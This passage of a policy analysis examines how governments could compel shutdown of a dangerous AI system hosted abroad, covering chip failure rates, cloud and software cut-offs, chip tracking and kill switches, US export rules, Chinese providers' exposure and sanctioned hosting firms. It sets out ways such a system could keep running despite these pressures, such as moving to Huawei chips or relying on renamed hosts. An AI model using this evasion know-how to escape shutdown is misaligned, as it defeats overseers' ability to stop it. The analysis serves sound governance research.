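| 1 | 9,700 | 9,100 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 7,500 | 5,100 |
| 5 | 8,500 | 6,200 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 7,100 | 3,900 | 1,100 |

One large model can run on far fewer chips. The biggest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, or weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so one copy needs two servers, or 16 chips. If the dangerous model is ten times larger and needs 160 chips per copy, the cluster could run 62 copies at first. After five years without replacements, it could still run about 39 at the 9 per cent rate, and about 20 even at the BLOOM rate.

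Running a finished model is also less fragile than training one. The chips in a training job work in step, so a single failure may force the whole job to restart. Copies of a finished model can run separately, so a failed chip stops only the copy that was using it. Operators also keep spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open model, reports hardware trouble almost every week and four servers kept in reserve for the 60 in use. In a 10,000-chip cluster, the same proportion of spares would cover about nine months of failures at the 9 per cent rate. An operator who expected a ban could stockpile more beforehand, as Huawei did.

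A hardware ban alone would therefore take years to have much effect. If the system were dangerous only while it had at least half of the cluster, it would stay dangerous for about seven years at the 9 per cent rate and about 20 years at the newer, lower rate. If one copy were enough, chip failures would take decades to stop it. Within a 72-hour deadline, only about seven of the 10,000 chips would fail.

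If the data centre's owner has already defied the threat of a ban, imposing it won't stop the machines already running there. A ban could still stop the operator from adding copies of the system or training a more capable successor.

### What else a running cluster needs

A data centre relies on outside suppliers for more than chips. The table sorts the main supplies by how soon losing them would cause trouble. The timings are estimates because there is no known published test of cutting a large AI cluster off from all its foreign suppliers.

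| How soon | What the host or operator loses | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | A rented cloud account | The provider ends the computing job |
| Hours | Management software that runs on a foreign company's servers | Staff can't log in or start new jobs, though existing ones may continue |
| Hours | Network transit, the connection to the wider internet | Outside users lose access, but the machines keep computing |
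| Weeks to months | Security certificates | Users' browsers and programs stop trusting the connection |
| Weeks to months | Paid software licences | Some programs stop when their licence expires |
| Weeks to months | Foreign payments | The host can't pay overseas suppliers or collect from overseas customers |
| Months to years | Driver and firmware updates | Bugs and security holes build up |
| Years | Spare chips | The cluster slowly shrinks |

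Only losing a rented cloud account would reliably suspend the system, and that requires the provider to act. Heim and colleagues explain that providers already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware, which could help them recognise a large AI job without reading the customer's data.

Losing network transit would matter most if the danger came from what the system did online, such as attacking hospitals in another country. But a large data centre usually has more than one network supplier, and a domestic company can replace a foreign one. The system could also carry on with work that needs no connection, such as designing a weapon.

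An AI system's machines can keep computing without a public certificate, which lets a user's computer check that it has reached the right website. Public certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days, and an issuer can revoke one sooner. But the operator can get another from a different issuer, or create its own and set its users' computers to trust it.

Someone who only wants to keep a finished model running can do without software updates, because an old driver will still operate the chip it came with. The main risk is that hackers may find security holes that nobody will repair. *TrainMover* (2024) describes training clusters, by contrast, as needing frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches and new drivers, and Meta's maintenance work interrupted Llama 3's training at least once a day.

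Some goods depend on continuing help from their maker. ASML's engineers service its lithography machines in customers' factories, so American lawmakers have tried to restrict servicing as well as sales. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that one bill, the MATCH Act, once included a ban on servicing certain machines, but the latest version would let companies do the work with US permission. AI servers need much less help from their makers, because a data centre's own technicians can swap a failed server for a spare.

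Foreign customers are also trying to make service cut-offs less sudden, and American cloud companies sell "sovereign cloud" products to reassure them. According to Chavez, Google offers a version that can run fully disconnected from outside networks. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if the company has to stop service. Chavez argues that such arrangements can slow a cut-off but not prevent one. A system that kept working for months after the supplier left would help a hospital, but it would also help someone hosting a dangerous AI.

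### Three service cut-offs

Sanctions have led technology companies to withdraw services, or threaten to, in cases unrelated to AI. The results ranged from a bank collapsing to one official losing an email account.

**Amsterdam Trade Bank** was a Dutch bank owned by Russia's Alfa-Bank. The United States put it on the SDN List on 6 April 2022 in response to the invasion of Ukraine. A Dutch court declared it bankrupt on 22 April. The bank had enough assets to cover its debts, but other banks and suppliers would no longer deal with it. The Dutch press reported that it also lost its Microsoft email.

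This is the most severe of the three cases, since a solvent company stopped operating in 16 days. How much the technology mattered is unclear, because a bank that can't make payments is in serious trouble even if its email works. The Dutch government also supported sanctions on Russia and had no wish to protect a Russian-owned bank. A government that refused to cooperate might have provided other software and guaranteed the bank's payments.

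The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in India. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. On 22 July, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and staff lost access to email and other office tools. India opposed the EU's sanctions, and no US order required the suspension. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to an Indian provider. Microsoft restored service by 30 July.

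Nayara's refinery kept running throughout, although it had to cut output as shipowners and buyers became cautious. The company had lost its office software but still controlled its plant. A data centre that ran its own machines would be in a similar position if it lost Microsoft email. If Microsoft had been hosting the system that others wanted stopped, cutting off service would have stopped it. The case also shows how a firm in a state that rejects the sanctions can resist a cut-off, since Microsoft had a large business in India to protect and an Indian court could hear the complaint.

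**The International Criminal Court** case was narrower and is still disputed. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft maintained that it had never suspended its services to the court, but it had to correct what it had told the British Parliament about who disconnected Khan.

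The court disconnected one user and kept service for everyone else, reportedly after Microsoft threatened to cut off the whole court. If so, the court faced a demand much closer to what a cloud provider would face in an AI emergency than an order to close a whole bank would be. But the court depended on Microsoft for its everyday work, and the Dutch government was not forbidding it to comply. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product, which will make the same threat harder to repeat.

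### Chips that report their location or can be switched off

A remote off-switch would make chips more like a service, which can be cut off while in use. In one proposed design, each chip would need a new digital licence every few weeks, and would slow down or stop if the licence expired. The United States could then order the issuer to withhold the next licence. Spare parts would matter less, because even working chips would slow down or stop. No AI chip now on general sale is known to have such a control. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a similar remote shutdown for large clusters.

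Congress has concentrated on finding out where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to catch smugglers who send restricted chips to China. Under the original Senate version, the Commerce Department had 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, but it had not yet become law.

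A common proposal for checking a chip's location uses the time a signal takes to travel, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Nothing can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but couldn't make it look nearer than it is.

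The Act wouldn't create an off-switch. The version Huizenga (2026) offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would let Commerce choose among location signals, site inspections, company statements and other methods. It doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would disable a chip outside an approved area) or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. These clauses limit what the Act orders Commerce to do, but leave the department's other export-control powers in place.

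Huizenga's text is much weaker for chips already abroad. The duty to add a security mechanism applies only when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover a chip that stays in the same owner's rack. Commerce could try to verify the location and ownership of chips exported earlier, and could demand information from companies involved in the trade, but this information wouldn't let anyone stop a chip from running.

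The first requirements could also take a year to apply after the Act became law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal training, calculates from an earlier version that stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory for about four years. Huizenga's text has the same timetable. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be surprise visits, so a host could move chips before the inspectors came. That would make it harder to check a suspension as well as to catch smugglers.

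Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's location and monitors its health and performance, according to a December 2025 Reuters report carried by Republic World as *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Customers would choose whether to install it. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips and was looking at options for earlier generations.

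On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use this software, called Fleet Intelligence, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. The software might help verify a suspension, since performance data could show whether chips were idle, but only if the host left it running and did not tamper with the reports.

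In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected to compulsory chip tracking, calling the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Act, recalls Nvidia's representatives privately reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account.

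Nvidia's objection to a kill switch is stronger. It argued in August 2025 that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* makes a similar argument about the original Senate bill, which would have required officials to study ways to modify how chips function. American hospitals, banks and military systems may use the same chips, so anyone who stole control of the switch could disable those chips too. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce this risk but make the switch slower to use in an emergency.

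Beijing objects that the United States could use such features for spying or sabotage. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors", or hidden means of access. Nvidia denies that any of its chips have them. Beijing's suspicion of a future kill switch is reasonable, because the switch's purpose would be to disable chips in another country against its government's wishes.

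That suspicion also limits what a switch could achieve. A government that expected to defy Washington would avoid buying chips with a switch or pay engineers to remove it, and it could also keep using older chips. The data centre in Case C might accept a switch to get the best American chips, which could make a future AI system there easier to stop. The large Chinese provider in Case A would have good reason to refuse, and Beijing would probably not allow it to agree.

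## How exposed Chinese cloud providers are

No outside government can switch off the chips already inside China, so a foreign government's influence over the provider in Case A depends on what else that provider could lose. The provider would most likely resemble one of five companies: Alibaba, which began in online shopping; Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business; the telecoms company Huawei; the search company Baidu; or ByteDance, which created TikTok and sells cloud computing as Volcano Engine.

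The debt and revenue entries below describe each whole group, because the groups don't publish comparable figures for their clouds.

| Provider | US-designed chips | Chinese chips | Computing rented abroad | Share listings and dollar debt | Revenue from abroad | US lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Number unknown | Its own T-Head chips | Mainly South-East Asia, partly through Megaspeed | New York and Hong Kong; dollar bonds, including $3.2 billion of convertibles sold in 2025 | About 13% from its international shopping arm (year to March 2025) | Pentagon list; its Singapore unit Apex is on the Entity List |
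| Tencent Cloud | About 230,000 Nvidia chips bought in 2024; total unknown | Huawei and Enflame | Japan, through Datasection; other sites unknown | Hong Kong; about $19 billion of notes at the end of 2024, mostly in dollars | At least 9%, from games (2024) | Pentagon list of January 2025 |
| Huawei Cloud | Probably few recent ones | Its own Ascend chips | None known | Unlisted; few dollar bonds left | About 29% (2024) | Entity List since 2019; Pentagon list of January 2025 |
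| Baidu AI Cloud | Number unknown | Its own Kunlun chips | Unknown | New York and Hong Kong; several billion dollars of bonds | Very little | Pentagon list |
| ByteDance's Volcano Engine | About 230,000 Nvidia chips bought in 2024; total unknown | Its own designs, Huawei and Cambricon | Mainly South-East Asia | Unlisted; dollar bank loans, current amount unknown | About 25% (2024) | None known |

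The research firm Omdia estimated the chip purchases. ByteDance publishes no accounts, so its revenue share comes from press reports. The other revenue and debt figures come from the companies' own reports.

The Pentagon list is the mildest of the American lists. Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) includes Alibaba and Baidu because of alleged ties to China's industry ministry and the commission that manages its state-owned companies. A place on this list limits a company's business with the Pentagon and worries investors, but it freezes nothing. (In October 2026 an American judge blocked some of the restrictions on Alibaba.)

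The five providers are exposed in different ways. Baidu is listed in New York but has hardly any foreign customers. ByteDance is not publicly traded, but it earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad. Alibaba is exposed on every count, so it is the best model for Case A if the question is how much Washington could threaten.

### Chips for data centres in China

The US has already cut China off from most of the chips it could threaten to withhold. In January 2026, it began considering export licences case by case for AI chips below a performance limit, including Nvidia's H200 (BIS, 2026). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that each customer could buy at most 75,000 H200s and that sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to Chinese customers remained forbidden. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping even the H200, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI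 hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

Beijing has also been restricting Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's AI chips. In August 2025, regulators told companies to stop ordering them, and later barred ByteDance from using them in its new data centres, as Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* reports. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company. A threat to stop selling chips for use in China would therefore put little pressure on a provider. An offer to resume sales might matter more, but only if Beijing let the provider accept.

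Chinese factories can't yet make up the shortfall. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 per cent of the American total. He adds that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

This shortage limits how many new systems Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve. It does much less to stop one finished system from running. Even the lower estimate for Huawei is nearly 400 times the 160 chips that one copy of a very large model might need.

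### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies lawfully got round the ban on buying the best chips by renting them in other countries. A company in Hangzhou pays a data-centre owner in Malaysia, sends its data and programs over the internet to chips that never enter China, and gets back a trained model.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. They could also have rented chips in the United States, but they probably preferred other countries because American officials can monitor domestic data centres more easily. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips rented abroad could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, as CNA reports.

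Tencent's best-known arrangement for using restricted chips involves Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing data into AI data centres. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Datasection had committed most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips to Tencent, through an intermediary, under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. Its first site was in Osaka. The arrangement let Tencent use chips that Nvidia wasn't allowed to sell it, while Datasection kept possession of them.

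Renting chips abroad made these companies more capable but also more vulnerable, because the owner of a rented chip can stop the job running on it. The owners in these cases are in Japan or Malaysia, whose governments have much better relations with the United States than China's does. If the dangerous system were running in Osaka, the United States could get it stopped fairly easily. In Case A it runs in China, so losing the Osaka chips would set back the provider's other work without stopping the system.

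### The remote-access rule

Washington began to use this vulnerability in November 2026. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November makes companies get a licence to supply, and in some cases to keep operating, chips that Chinese customers use from a distance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the conditions, which amount to four questions:

1. Are the goods advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology?
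2. Are they going to a data centre outside the United States, or are they already in one?
3. Does the data centre provide computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo?
4. Does that computing exceed 12 million units of "total processing performance", adding together any linked sites?

If all four answers are yes, a licence is required, and BIS decides case by case whether to grant it. The third question covers 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

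BIS calculates processing performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 manages about 1,979 trillion operations on 8-bit numbers, so:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000, which lowers the limit to roughly 333 chips. If Tencent rents even half of Datasection's 15,000 chips, it is using more than 20 times the permitted amount. This part of the rule applies worldwide, so Japan is not exempt.

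A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Buyers with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among approved companies. An owner in Case C would therefore already be dealing with BIS over its next chip delivery.

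The rule leaves several things out:

- Rentals below the limit need no licence under the data-centre test.
- The rule also spares computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what products or videos to show people, as long as someone files a report. This is useful to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations, but the exception doesn't cover a system that generates new content.
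- Data centres inside the United States appear to fall outside the test, since it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries.
- A Chinese company running Chinese chips in China is untouched.

#### Chips already installed

Export controls usually don't affect chips that have already been delivered, and BIS at first followed that pattern. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that sellers needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations anywhere outside the United States. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement predated the worldwide rule the Trump administration had declined to enforce. But BIS (2026) told law-abiding data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance didn't require them to stop using chips they already had.

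The November rule goes further. An operator that already provides a large amount of computing to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If an operator starts serving such a customer later, BIS will treat the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, even though the chips haven't moved.

BIS may not be able to enforce this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition an unlicensed operator would break. BIS had long advised that selling computing power was outside its authority, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to grant it this power, but Congress has not passed the bill. An operator could therefore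 argue that BIS has exceeded its authority.

Most operators will probably obey anyway, because they want more chips. According to The Vanguard USA, those that don't get a licence face restrictions on future exports. The chokepoint view is most convincing here, because the operator gives up one group of customers, usually without objection from its own government, and in return can buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

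The rule also requires a chip seller to collect records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who ultimately owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use. In an emergency, these records could help American officials find a dangerous system in a rented data centre, though not one inside China.

#### The first effects

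The rule affected spending plans within weeks. According to people quoted in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. All three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

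Smaller developers may suffer more. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to over a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

More spending can't solve the problem quickly, because Chinese chip makers lack capacity. The same rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to get TSMC or Samsung to make their chips, and TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might build less than its target of 20 gigawatts of data centres.

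These effects are large for a rule less than a month old, but they all involve training new models or adding capacity. There is no report of a Chinese company withdrawing a finished model because of the rule.

### Megaspeed and Apex

On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, BIS put seven companies on the Entity List. The main one was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Another was Apex Enterprise Solutions, through which Alibaba did business with Megaspeed.

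According to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, when Megaspeed was about two months old. That June, Apex paid up to $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed pledged shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as security. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia hardware within a week of the payment. It eventually bought about $4.6 billion worth, more than any other company in South-East Asia, and rented much of the computing power to Alibaba.

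Apex paid around $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies, according to a source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Such payments are common because young data-centre companies often need a committed customer before they can afford chips. A customer that pays in advance can lose its deposit as well as its access to computing.

American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was sending chips on to China. American and Singaporean officers visited the company in 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it that June. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months later, after news that Nvidia's chief executive had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Beijing calls the suspicion groundless, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Ten days before the listing, on 13 November, Treasury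 Secretary Bessent complained in public that the Commerce Department still hadn't listed the company.

The procedure was quick, but deciding to use it took about two years. A dangerous AI system would attract attention faster than a suspected smuggler, but officials would face the same disagreement between departments about whether to punish a large Chinese company. The remote-access rule shows signs of such a disagreement, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it.

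Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and promises to pursue every legal option. But a mere risk of diversion is hard to disprove, so Alibaba has no obvious way to get Apex off the list.

Tom's Hardware explains that the listing changes how BIS treats licence applications, even without the footnote 4 that former official Chris McGuire wanted. The new country rules require a licence that BIS might grant, but for a listed company BIS presumes it will refuse. It's unclear whether BIS left the footnote out by mistake or on purpose.

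Malaysia's response may hurt Megaspeed more than either rule. The day after the listing, its trade ministry said it would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies. Operators who follow that advice can turn off the companies' servers, which an Entity Listing doesn't do by itself. The American listing led to this pressure so quickly because Malaysia's government chose to help, whereas Beijing would do the opposite in Case A.

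Alibaba is not on the Entity List. It owns Apex through a Cayman Islands holding company, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, and even the suspended affiliates rule wouldn't extend a subsidiary's listing to its parent. But Apex's security over Speedmatrix's equipment may now be worth much less, because taking the chips in place of the money it is owed would probably require a licence that BIS would refuse.

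Global Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that the tighter controls have led banks and private credit funds to reassess planned loans for data centres in South-East Asia, because the borrowers could lose their main Chinese customers.

### What an SDN listing would do

OFAC has never put a company like Alibaba or Tencent on the SDN List, so any estimate of the effects of such a listing has to rely on the rules and on smaller or milder cases.

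Alibaba's shares trade in New York as receipts that an American bank issues against its ordinary shares. If OFAC added Alibaba to its sanctions list, American brokers would have to stop trading the receipts, and American owners could sell them only if OFAC gave them a licence, as it did for Rusal's investors. Alibaba's ordinary shares would still trade in Hong Kong, where Tencent also has its main listing, but many of the banks and funds that trade there need access to dollars and would be wary of handling the shares.

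A company usually pays interest on its dollar bonds through an American bank, which would have to freeze the money under blocking sanctions. Bondholders might then declare a default even though the company had tried to pay, and one default can allow other lenders to demand early repayment. The company could offer to pay in yuan, but bondholders would have to agree, and American bondholders would need OFAC's permission.

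**Foreign cloud regions.** Alibaba and Tencent both run data centres in the United States, which OFAC could freeze immediately. It could not directly freeze their machines in Frankfurt or Singapore, but American landlords, network companies and software suppliers serving those sites would have to withdraw, and many other companies would withdraw out of caution. Multinational customers would quickly start moving their data.

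#### How markets reacted before

Share prices have fallen even when companies were put on lists far weaker than OFAC's SDN List. Xiaomi's shares fell about 10 per cent in Hong Kong the day after the Pentagon listed it in January 2021. Tencent's fell about 7 per cent in a day when the Pentagon added it to its list in January 2025, although the listing had almost no direct effect on its business. Rusal lost about half its value in one day after OFAC put it on the SDN List.

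A large Chinese provider would probably fall more than Tencent did but less than Rusal did. Rusal sold most of its metal abroad and depended on foreign lenders, whereas Alibaba and Tencent earn most of their money in China.

A lower share price costs shareholders money, but it doesn't reduce the company's cash or make its servers more expensive to run. It does make managers poorer and new shares harder to sell, and shareholders will complain. China's three state telecoms carriers lost their New York listings in January 2021 under an American ban on investment in companies with military ties. Seven months later, China Telecom raised about 47 billion yuan by selling shares in Shanghai, and China Mobile did the same soon afterwards. The delisting didn't interrupt either company's large cloud business.

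#### Cash and customers at home

Alibaba had about 597 billion yuan ($82 billion) in cash and other liquid investments at the end of March 2025, and Tencent had over 400 billion yuan at the end of 2024. Heavy spending on AI has probably reduced Alibaba's reserve since then. It spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to CNA. Some of the cash may be in dollars, which would be much harder to use after a sanctions listing.

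Domestic income is the better protection. Alibaba's revenue that quarter was almost 272 billion yuan. If its international shopping arm still brings in about 13 per cent, losing it all would leave roughly 236 billion yuan. The cloud and AI business earned about 61 billion yuan, and the consultant Jacob Cooke told CNA that a significant part of its AI revenue comes from China. Chinese customers pay in yuan through Chinese banks, and the data centres' electricity bills are also in yuan.

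An SDN listing would therefore make Alibaba smaller and much less ambitious, but Alibaba could almost certainly keep its Chinese data centres running.

### What this means for Case A

Suppose the provider in Case A has Alibaba's finances, and Washington imposes every measure at once. Within days, an SDN listing would halt trading in its New York shares and freeze dollar payments, and foreign customers would start to leave. Over the next weeks and months, the provider would lose the computing it rents abroad, as data-centre owners failed to get licences or decided that one Chinese customer wasn't worth the risk. A ban on new chips would hurt it over years, and less than it once would have, because the US and Chinese governments have already restricted the chip trade.

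None of these channels physically reaches a computer inside China. They could stop the dangerous system only by persuading the provider to stop it.

Judged only by the money at stake, persuasion ought to work on Alibaba. Its international shopping arm took in about $18 billion in the year to March 2025. No sensible manager would risk that foreign business, the bonds and the New York shares to keep an AI operator as a customer, even one paying half a billion dollars a year for computing. If Beijing stayed out of the matter, a provider like Alibaba might well suspend the system within the 72 hours. The same is probably true of Tencent and ByteDance. It is less clear for Baidu, which has few foreign customers and would mostly be protecting its investors.

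Huawei Cloud is a harder target. It has spent years without TSMC's newest chips, it has no public shares, and it makes the processors that its Chinese competitors are now queuing to buy, so threatening it with export controls would be close to pointless. Washington could still threaten to put Huawei on the SDN List, where it has never been. Huawei still earns more than a quarter of its revenue abroad, and a listing could cost it much of that. But after years of penalties with no published terms for ending them, Huawei would have little reason to trust an offer of relief.

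That gives a government determined to protect the system an obvious place to move it. Adapting a program written for Nvidia's chips to run well on Huawei's could take weeks or longer, but some Chinese developers have already done part of this work. DeepSeek has been working with Huawei and other Chinese chip makers, so a system from a developer like that might be ready to leave Alibaba's data centre soon after Washington first makes contact.

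## Small hosting firms and data centres in other states

The small hosting firm in Case B has few of the foreign customers, dollar debts and shareholders that make Alibaba vulnerable. The operator of the data centre in Case C still wants chips that only American companies sell. The best evidence on small hosting firms comes from four that governments sanctioned in 2025 for serving criminals. For data centres, it comes from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

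### Four sanctioned hosts

"Bulletproof" hosts rent servers to hackers and ignore complaints from victims and the police. Like the firm in Case B, they tolerate harmful customers. Three of these four hosts are based in Russia, which rarely helps Western investigators.

| Host | Sanctions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers (Russia) | 11 February 2025: US, UK, Australia | Dutch police seized 127 servers the next day; its website was still up after 22 days |
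| Stark Industries (UK-registered, Moldovan owners) | 20 May 2025: EU | The business had a new name after 9 days and ran for another year |
| Aeza (Russia) | 1 July 2025: US, with British help | Its network addresses began moving to a new company within 24 hours |
| Media Land (Russia) | 19 November 2025: US, UK, Australia | Malicious activity fell sharply in December, but the network was still active after 64 days |

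Stark's owners knew about the EU sanctions in advance. Radio Free Europe published leaked details of the EU's plans 12 days before the listing, and Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) dates the first changes in Stark's network to 10 April, almost six weeks before the listing. The EU had not listed Stark's parent company, which then relaunched the business as THE.Hosting under a Dutch company, WorkTitans. Recorded Future, which sells data on hacking threats, judged the sanctions "largely ineffective".

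OFAC listed Aeza under the cyber order that might also cover an AI host. In *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, the U.S. Treasury accuses the company of hosting ransomware gangs and programs that stole data from American defence contractors. Russian police had already arrested Aeza's chief executive and general director over an online drug market that used its servers, but another co-owner took over and kept the company running. The Russian authorities could evidently act against a local host when they objected to its customer.

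Aeza's first successor company appeared on the day of the sanctions, according to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Silent Push, another security company, saw IP addresses moving to a second successor on 20 July. Governments sanctioned both successors in November, 141 days after sanctioning Aeza. By early February 2026, some of the addresses had moved again, to an Estonian company that Recorded Future believes Aeza runs.

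Of the four cases, Media Land is the most encouraging for sanctions. Recorded Future thinks the sanctions listing may explain why malicious activity on Media Land's network fell in December. But Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* found the network still hosting fake delivery websites and scanning the internet for weakly protected devices between 22 and 29 January. Activity on Aeza's network rose in the month after the November sanctions, so some of Media Land's customers may have changed hosts, though nobody is known to have traced them. The EU did not sanction Media Land until July 2026, according to the American law firm Willkie (2026).

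Security companies can see which addresses are active and what traffic they send, but usually not which customer is responsible. They also sell tools for blocking such networks, which gives them a reason to stress that the danger continues. No government is known to have offered any of the four hosts relief in return for dropping a named customer. The record is therefore better evidence of whether small hosts can survive sanctions than of whether they would obey a precise demand.

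### When police took the machines

Dutch police removed Zservers' machines from an Amsterdam data centre on 12 February 2025. They could act so soon after the sanctions because they had been investigating for more than a year, according to Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers*. *Dutch police takes down bulletproof hosting hub linked to 80+ cybercrime cases* (Paganini, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the police seized another 250 servers from a host they did not name that had come up in more than 80 criminal investigations.

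The largest seizure targeted Stark's successor. On 18 May 2026, 363 days after the EU's listing, Dutch financial investigators took more than 800 servers and arrested two men, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Customers received a message saying their data was permanently lost. One of the arrested men, Andrey Nesterenko, ran MIRhosting, which connected WorkTitans to the internet. He denies supporting cybercrime and says the equipment was transferred before the sanctions, and not to evade them.

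Investigators accuse the men of making resources available to sanctioned parties. The EU's sanctions had not persuaded the host to act, but Dutch officers could enforce them as criminal law against people and machines in the Netherlands.

Even this seizure did not stop the whole network. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* covers a year of monitoring the network with decoy computers that record attacks. About 20 of the network's addresses probed the decoys on the day of the raid, and 32 did two days later. After eight days, the network had withdrawn about a third of the address ranges it had recently used, and the rest were still live. Some of the live addresses may belong to servers in other countries, which the Dutch could not reach.

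Seizing a machine is certain to stop it, but in Case B no friendly police force can reach it. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Media Land was based in St Petersburg but also operated in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. Western police could in principle have unplugged its servers in Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, but an AI operator who expected trouble would keep the system in Russia or China.

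### Why small hosts are hard to press

A bulletproof host has little to lose by defying the US government. It can accept payment in cryptocurrency, as Zservers did according to SecurityWeek, and it needs no American bank. OFAC warns in its entry for Media Land that foreigners who deal with the company may face secondary sanctions, but that warning deters only partners that do business in dollars.

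Complying would also seriously damage such a host's business. Its selling point is that it tolerates customers whom others reject, so if it dropped one under foreign pressure, the rest would have reason to leave. A large cloud provider would lose far less by dropping one customer, and might even improve its reputation.

A small host can also change its name faster than governments can add the new one to a sanctions list, and it may keep the same staff and machines. Aeza's first successor appeared in less than a day, but governments took 141 days to list it. Officials could shorten that delay in an emergency, but they would still have to find each successor and gather evidence against it.

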